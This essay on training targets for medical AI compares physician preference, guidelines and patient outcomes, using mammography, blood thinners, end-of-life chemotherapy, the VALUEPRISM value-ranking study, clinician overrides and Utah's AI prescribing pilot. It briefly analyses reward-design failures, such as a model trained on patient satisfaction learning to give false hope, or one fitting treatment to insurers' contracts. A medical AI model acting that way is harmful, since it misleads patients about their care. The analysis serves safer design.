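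The credit for questions in the simulated clinics was calculated, so it did not depend on anyone's approval. But the calculation needs the probability of every finding in every condition, which the team knew only because it had invented the patients. A hospital would have to get those probabilities from records or experts. Reducing uncertainty is also not always useful, because an answer may clarify the diagnosis without changing the treatment.

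If doctors are better at spotting relevant information than at combining it, as in the Hodgkin's study, they could reward a model for collecting the right information, while patient outcomes could be used to train how the model uses it. Doctors' approval is a poorer basis for rewarding the treatment itself, as the CAST drugs show.

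## When should expert preference give way to guidelines or outcomes?

A single medical AI may read scans, choose drugs and talk to dying patients, and a developer has no reason to train it for all three tasks with the same reward. It is better to ask, for each decision, what evidence exists and who can judge the answer.

### Tests for a training target

Outcomes are the best target if developers can see them for nearly every patient, see them soon enough to train on them, and know that patients care about them. If a developer loses track of 100 patients out of 1,000, strokes among those 100 could reverse a comparison between two treatments whose stroke rates differ by only one or two percentage points.

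The developer must also ask whether treated and untreated patients could differ in ways that nobody recorded. One check is to use the hospital's records to answer a question that randomised trials have already answered. If a drug appears harmful in the records but helped patients in trials, the developer should not trust the records on questions that no trial has addressed. Passing the check is less informative, because doctors' reasons for prescribing vary from drug to drug.

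A guideline is a good target when the trials behind it included patients like the one the AI is advising. If those trials would have excluded this patient, perhaps because of age or kidney failure, the recommendation is partly the guideline panel's guess. Developers could store the trials' entry rules with each grading criterion and give the criterion less weight for patients who would not have qualified.

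The reliability of expert preference depends on whether physicians find out about their own errors, one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, and on whether they can still judge the model's answers. To test the second, a developer could insert a known error into one of two good answers and count how often physicians choose the other one. Their choices are useful if they do so 90 times out of 100, but at 55 the choices mostly reflect something else, such as style. The developer should repeat the test with each new model, since better models may make errors that are harder to spot.

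| Target | What it needs | Typical failure | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert preference | Physicians who learn how their decisions turn out and can spot the model's errors | The model copies habits that physicians share | Plant known errors, and compare ratings with later outcomes |
| Guideline-grounded reward | Good trials in similar patients, and a current guideline | The model follows advice that does not fit the patient | Score separately the patients whom the trials excluded |
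| Outcome-grounded reward | Results for nearly every patient, and a record of why doctors chose each treatment | The model credits a treatment with differences between patients | Try to reproduce the result of a known trial, and follow up patients with no recorded result |

### Reading a mammogram

After a screening mammogram, a biopsy can usually show whether the woman has breast cancer. But radiologists order biopsies only when a scan looks suspicious, so only those scans get biopsy labels, a problem known as selective labels. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers. A model trained on those biopsies alone would treat the scans from the missed 30% of cancers as healthy.

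Developers can recover many of the missing labels by waiting. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, and a cancer registry can link it to the earlier scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 scans (31%) and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

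If the reward were based on radiologists' opinions, those 82 scans would be labelled normal, however carefully the radiologists looked. A reward based on later diagnoses could train the model to detect patterns that people can't see. Some of the tumours may have been too small to leave any pattern, but the German paper reports that one commercial program correctly classifies about half of interval cancers.

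Researchers also tested AI mammogram reading in MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan for 53,043 women, while two radiologists read every scan for another 52,872. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. This is good evidence that the AI did not miss more cancers, but the difference is too small to show that it missed fewer.

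*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. AI added 1.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening but removed only 0.2 per 1,000 in the following interval, so most of the extra cancers would have appeared after that interval or never caused symptoms. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small tumours would never have harmed the woman, and a reward for every cancer found would count those as successes. Later screening rounds and, eventually, deaths will show how many of the extra cancers mattered.

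Even so, outcomes are the best target here. Nearly every woman's outcome is known within about two years, and reading her scan does not change whether she already had cancer, so confounding by treatment is a minor problem.

### Choosing a blood thinner

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, and these can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) prevent many of these strokes but make serious bleeding more likely. Patients care about both strokes and serious bleeds, and both usually appear in the records because they bring patients to hospital.

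But the records fail the test for unrecorded differences. Doctors often withhold anticoagulants from patients who fall a lot, drink heavily or seem close to death. These patients tend to die sooner for other reasons and bleed more easily, so the records make the drugs look safer and better at preventing death than they are.

Guidelines are a better target because the trial evidence is unusually strong. Warfarin, the older standard drug, cut strokes by about two-thirds in trials. In four later trials with about 72,000 patients, newer anticoagulants caused about half as much bleeding in the brain as warfarin. Guidelines therefore recommend the newer drugs over warfarin for most patients.

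Outcome data still help estimate each patient's risk. Suppose a drug prevents two-thirds of strokes and causes ten serious bleeds per 1,000 patients a year. If patients have a 4% yearly risk of stroke, the drug prevents about 27 strokes per 1,000. If their risk is 0.6%, it prevents four, and treatment is worthwhile only if a stroke is at least 2.5 times as bad as a bleed. Doctors following guidelines estimate this risk with a points score for age, earlier strokes and other illnesses, which is a statistical rule of the kind Meehl favoured.

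The guideline target also needs exceptions. In the FRAIL-AF trial (2023), Linda Joosten and colleagues studied frail Dutch patients aged 75 or over who were already taking warfarin or a similar drug. Within a year, 15.3% of those who switched to a newer drug had significant bleeding, compared with 9.4% of those who did not switch. Earlier trials of the newer drugs had included few such patients. A criterion that rewarded recommending a newer drug to everyone would have favored advice that increased bleeding in these patients.

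### Discussing further chemotherapy

Suppose a 70-year-old man has colon cancer that has spread, and two kinds of chemotherapy have stopped working. A third might give him a few more weeks but would make him tired and sick for much of that time. He asks an AI whether he should have it.

Hospitals record how long patients with advanced cancer live, but rewarding an AI for survival would favour any treatment that added a day, whatever it did to the patient's remaining time. A patient may care more about being at home or well enough to attend a wedding, and few records include that. Oncologists also tend to offer more chemotherapy to fitter patients, so comparing survival with and without treatment would exaggerate its benefit. Randomised trials avoid this problem but often exclude patients who are this ill. A guideline can recommend discussing palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms,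 but it can't settle how much nausea a patient should accept for another week of life.

Expert preference is the most useful target for the conversation itself. Experienced physicians can judge whether the answer is honest about the prognosis, includes a question about what the patient hopes for and avoids frightening him needlessly. They see patients' reactions immediately, so they get at least some of the feedback that good intuition requires. The estimate of how long he might live should still come from outcomes where possible, because it has a definite answer. The patient should decide whether the extra weeks are worth it.

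### Choices that outcomes cannot settle

Many medical decisions depend partly on how people weigh conflicting values. A common framework in medical ethics has four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly and balancing individual and public good). The principles are unranked by design.

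*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test of how physicians and language models rank these principles in practice. It has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different principles. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharge them. Two physicians reviewed each case, and reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidates.

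Twenty-five American physicians then chose a recommendation in every case. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. These physicians could use hospital records to find out how often patients harm themselves after discharge and how often they avoid care after an involuntary stay, but they could not learn from any record how many days of lost freedom are justified to prevent one suicide attempt.

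VALUEPRISM infers the ranking from the choices. For each principle, an option scores +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Δ is the first option's score minus the second's. The study then finds the weights w that best explain the probability p of choosing the first option:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w_A·Δ_A + w_B·Δ_B + w_N·Δ_N + w_J·Δ_J

The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. Suppose holding the patient scores −2 on autonomy, +1 on beneficence, +1 on nonmaleficence and −1 on justice relative to discharge. With weights of 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, the sum is −0.4, which means a 40% chance of choosing to hold the patient. If the weight on autonomy fell to 0.1 and the medical facts stayed the same, the sum would be 0.6 and the chance 65%.

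Chandak and colleagues converted the weights into shares of 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight of the 12 models they tested were within the range of individual physicians. For the other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, autonomy's share was only 6.1% to 12.8%.

These shares are less certain than they look, because they depend on a judgement about which principles each option promotes. When other physicians relabelled the cases, they agreed on only 59% of the labels, and the new labels changed the top principle for six of the 12 models. The ranking of the models by distance from the physician panel changed much less. The study is therefore stronger evidence that some models differ from this panel than it is evidence of each model's top principle.

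The models were also consistent. Each answered every case ten times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine of the ten times in 82% of cases. Its answers were no more likely to vary on cases that divided the physicians. Patients who ask the same model will therefore usually get the same recommendation, even where two doctors may reasonably disagree. Training on majority votes would encourage this, because they don't show how closely the physicians were split.

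Some of the physicians' disagreement may still be noise. Each physician answered each case only once, so the data cannot show whether an answer was a firm conviction or a passing judgement. The study found clear evidence of unequal priorities in only 11 of the 25 physicians. The panel was also a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals.

### Whose preference should count?

Physicians disagreed about the VALUEPRISM cases even though every case states what the patient or their representative wants. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about the right treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. A model trained on physicians' choices would learn those beliefs and apply them to patients who do not share them.

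For decisions like the one about chemotherapy, the patient has a stronger claim to decide than the physician, because the patient lives with the result. Knowing more about the likely effects of treatment doesn't make the physician a better judge of whether they are worth it. The patient's claim is weaker when other people bear some of the harm, as with unnecessary antibiotics, or when the patient is too ill to decide.

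Developers should not, however, simply replace physicians' ratings with patients' ratings, because a reward based on patients' satisfaction could teach a model to give false hope. In 2012, Jane Weeks and colleagues published a survey of 1,193 American patients who had received chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Most did not understand that chemotherapy was very unlikely to cure them, and those who rated their doctor's communication most highly were more likely to be mistaken.

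It would be safer to use physicians, guidelines and outcome data to check whether the model describes the options truthfully, and the patient's stated priorities to decide which option it should recommend. A developer could train this by writing several versions of a case that differ only in the patient's wishes, and rewarding the model for changing its recommendation when those differences justify it.

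In a similar test in VALUEPRISM, three models changed their recommendation 3% of the time when they saw the same case again, less than 9% when the team reworded the sentences about values, and 23% when it reversed their meaning. Chandak and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to values. But the models kept the same recommendation about three-quarters of the time after the reversal, and some of those answers may have been right, since the medical facts had not changed. The paper treats it as an open question whether developers can reliably steer a model towards a particular patient's priorities.

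### Using expert knowledge to constrain an outcome model

Developers can also combine the targets for a single prediction. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used data from 85,432 men with prostate cancer to build models to predict who would be alive ten years after surgery or radiotherapy. Without constraints, a model trained on more than 68,000 patients still learned some implausible patterns, such as sometimes predicting higher survival as the cancer's stage got worse.

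The team asked five clinicians which factors should always lower survival as they increase, if everything else stays the same. Their answers and a further discussion produced nine factors, including age, tumour stage and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein measured in the blood. The team then trained a second model whose predicted survival could not rise as any of these factors increased. Both models had an AUC of 0.77.

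Since the two models were equally accurate, clinicians' knowledge could decide between them without reducing accuracy. Their knowledge also improved accuracy when the model had only 100 or 200 patients to learn from. Constraints that contradicted what clinicians expected made predictions worse, so checking accuracy can catch some bad rules. A rule based on clinicians' knowledge might have stopped the pneumonia models from treating asthma as protective.

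An equal AUC does not show that the constrained model would lead to better treatment, because the model still predicts survival under the care these men received. The data also make survival look worse than it was, because the team had to drop men who were alive when last contacted but had less than ten years of follow-up, while keeping those who had died.

Vallon and colleagues also wanted to know whether clinicians could improve such a model by comparing predictions, much as physicians compare answers from a language model. Six clinicians each looked at charts for 36 patients, showing which factors had most influenced each of the two models. The odds of choosing the constrained model rose by about 34% for each unit of difference between the two models' explanations. This suggests that clinicians can sometimes recognise the model that follows their rules. The team did not train a model on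 these choices, so the complete feedback loop is only a proposal.

### Learning from clinicians who reject the AI's advice

When a doctor rejects an AI's recommendation and does something else, they have in effect chosen between two actions. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose training on these overrides and checking the result against what later happened to the patients. This would combine expert preference with outcomes and use decisions about real patients.

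Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons why doctors override advice, using examples such as a recommendation to start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital stays for heart failure.

| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient admits to not taking their medicines | Add the information to the record |
| Medical disagreement | The patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
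| Practical limits | The visit is too short to explain the drug | Nothing, and leave the case out of training |
| Local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the model's information |
| Lack of skill or confidence | The clinician has never started this drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

If a developer treats every clinician override as medical disagreement, the model will stop recommending treatments that are correct but unfamiliar. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. The concern seems realistic, since clinical officers in the Penda trial did not fully follow most of the tool's appropriate alerts.

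Their remedy is to weight each choice by β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's estimated skill with that kind of decision, from 0 to 1. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject the drug and have a κ of 0.2, while the 15 who accept it have a κ of 0.9. If the developer sets β₀ to 0.1 and β₁ to 1, the rejections total 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the acceptances 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the model learns to keep recommending the drug. If the developer sets β₀ to 0.5 instead, the totals are 24.5 and 21, and the model learns not to recommend it.

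The estimate of skill is also circular, because a clinician counts as skilled if the reward model predicts their choices well, and the reward model learns mainly from clinicians who count as skilled. A doctor who is right when most colleagues are wrong would be rated as unskilled. Singh and colleagues therefore keep patient outcomes out of this training and use them as a separate check. If the actions that the reward model scores highly are associated with worse outcomes, the developer rejects the model and starts again. As they acknowledge, this check works only if the developer can tell whether the actions caused the outcomes, which brings back the problem of confounding.

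They point out another failure that would be hard to notice. If the model wrongly stops recommending a treatment, nobody can accept or reject it, so no new data can correct the mistake. Overrides become rarer, and the system appears to be improving. To detect this, the developer has to keep a list of recommendations the model no longer makes and retest some of them.

More questionably, the reward also depends on how insurers pay the clinic, so the same treatment for the same patient can earn different scores under different contracts. This may help explain clinicians' behavior, but using it to choose treatments could teach the model to fit treatment to the contract. The whole method is still a proposal. Singh and colleagues developed it while working with clinics at their company, Altitude, and say that tests of its predictions are under way.

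### Utah's prescribing pilot

Regulators also have to decide which target an AI must meet before it can act with less supervision. Utah has approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and will last a year. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and does not treat severe acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

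ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. Two physicians must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with any case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a clinician. (ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one physician in the first stage, and more frequent reviews later.) To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

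The agreement target can detect an AI that often departs from normal practice. If physicians would disagree with one in ten of its prescriptions, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in the first 100. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot, so it will probably pass.

But agreement cannot reveal a mistake that the physicians share. If they habitually prescribe an antibiotic gel on its own, which encourages resistant bacteria, they will approve the same choice by the AI. If the AI chose something better, the gate would count that as a disagreement. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before giving their opinion may also accept it too readily, so having them choose a treatment first would be a stricter test.

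The target also counts every disagreement equally, however dangerous the prescription. Utah handled this better in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that Doctronic graded disagreements by medical risk and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". After about three months, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

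The requirement for no serious adverse events would catch a common danger but not a rare one. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 patients in the second stage will. The last stage could also miss errors that cause no obvious side effect, such as treating another skin disease as acne, because a physician will never see most of those cases.

Utah's other safeguards include outside evaluators, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and approval does not mean that the state endorses the product. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves federal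 questions open, including whether the AI is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

Acne would be a good condition for an outcome-based gate because patients can see within a few months whether they got the result they are paying for, which is better skin. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients check in every week and that Nolla sends the state monthly reports, including any outcomes it has observed. Without a comparison group, though, the state cannot tell from those reports whether the AI's choices helped or the acne would have cleared up anyway. Patients who give up on treatment may also stop checking in.

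A randomised comparison would solve the first problem. If 60% of patients improve when a physician chooses the treatment and 70% improve when the AI does, a trial needs about 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 700 is slightly more than the 600 patients whose prescriptions physicians will already review in the first two stages.
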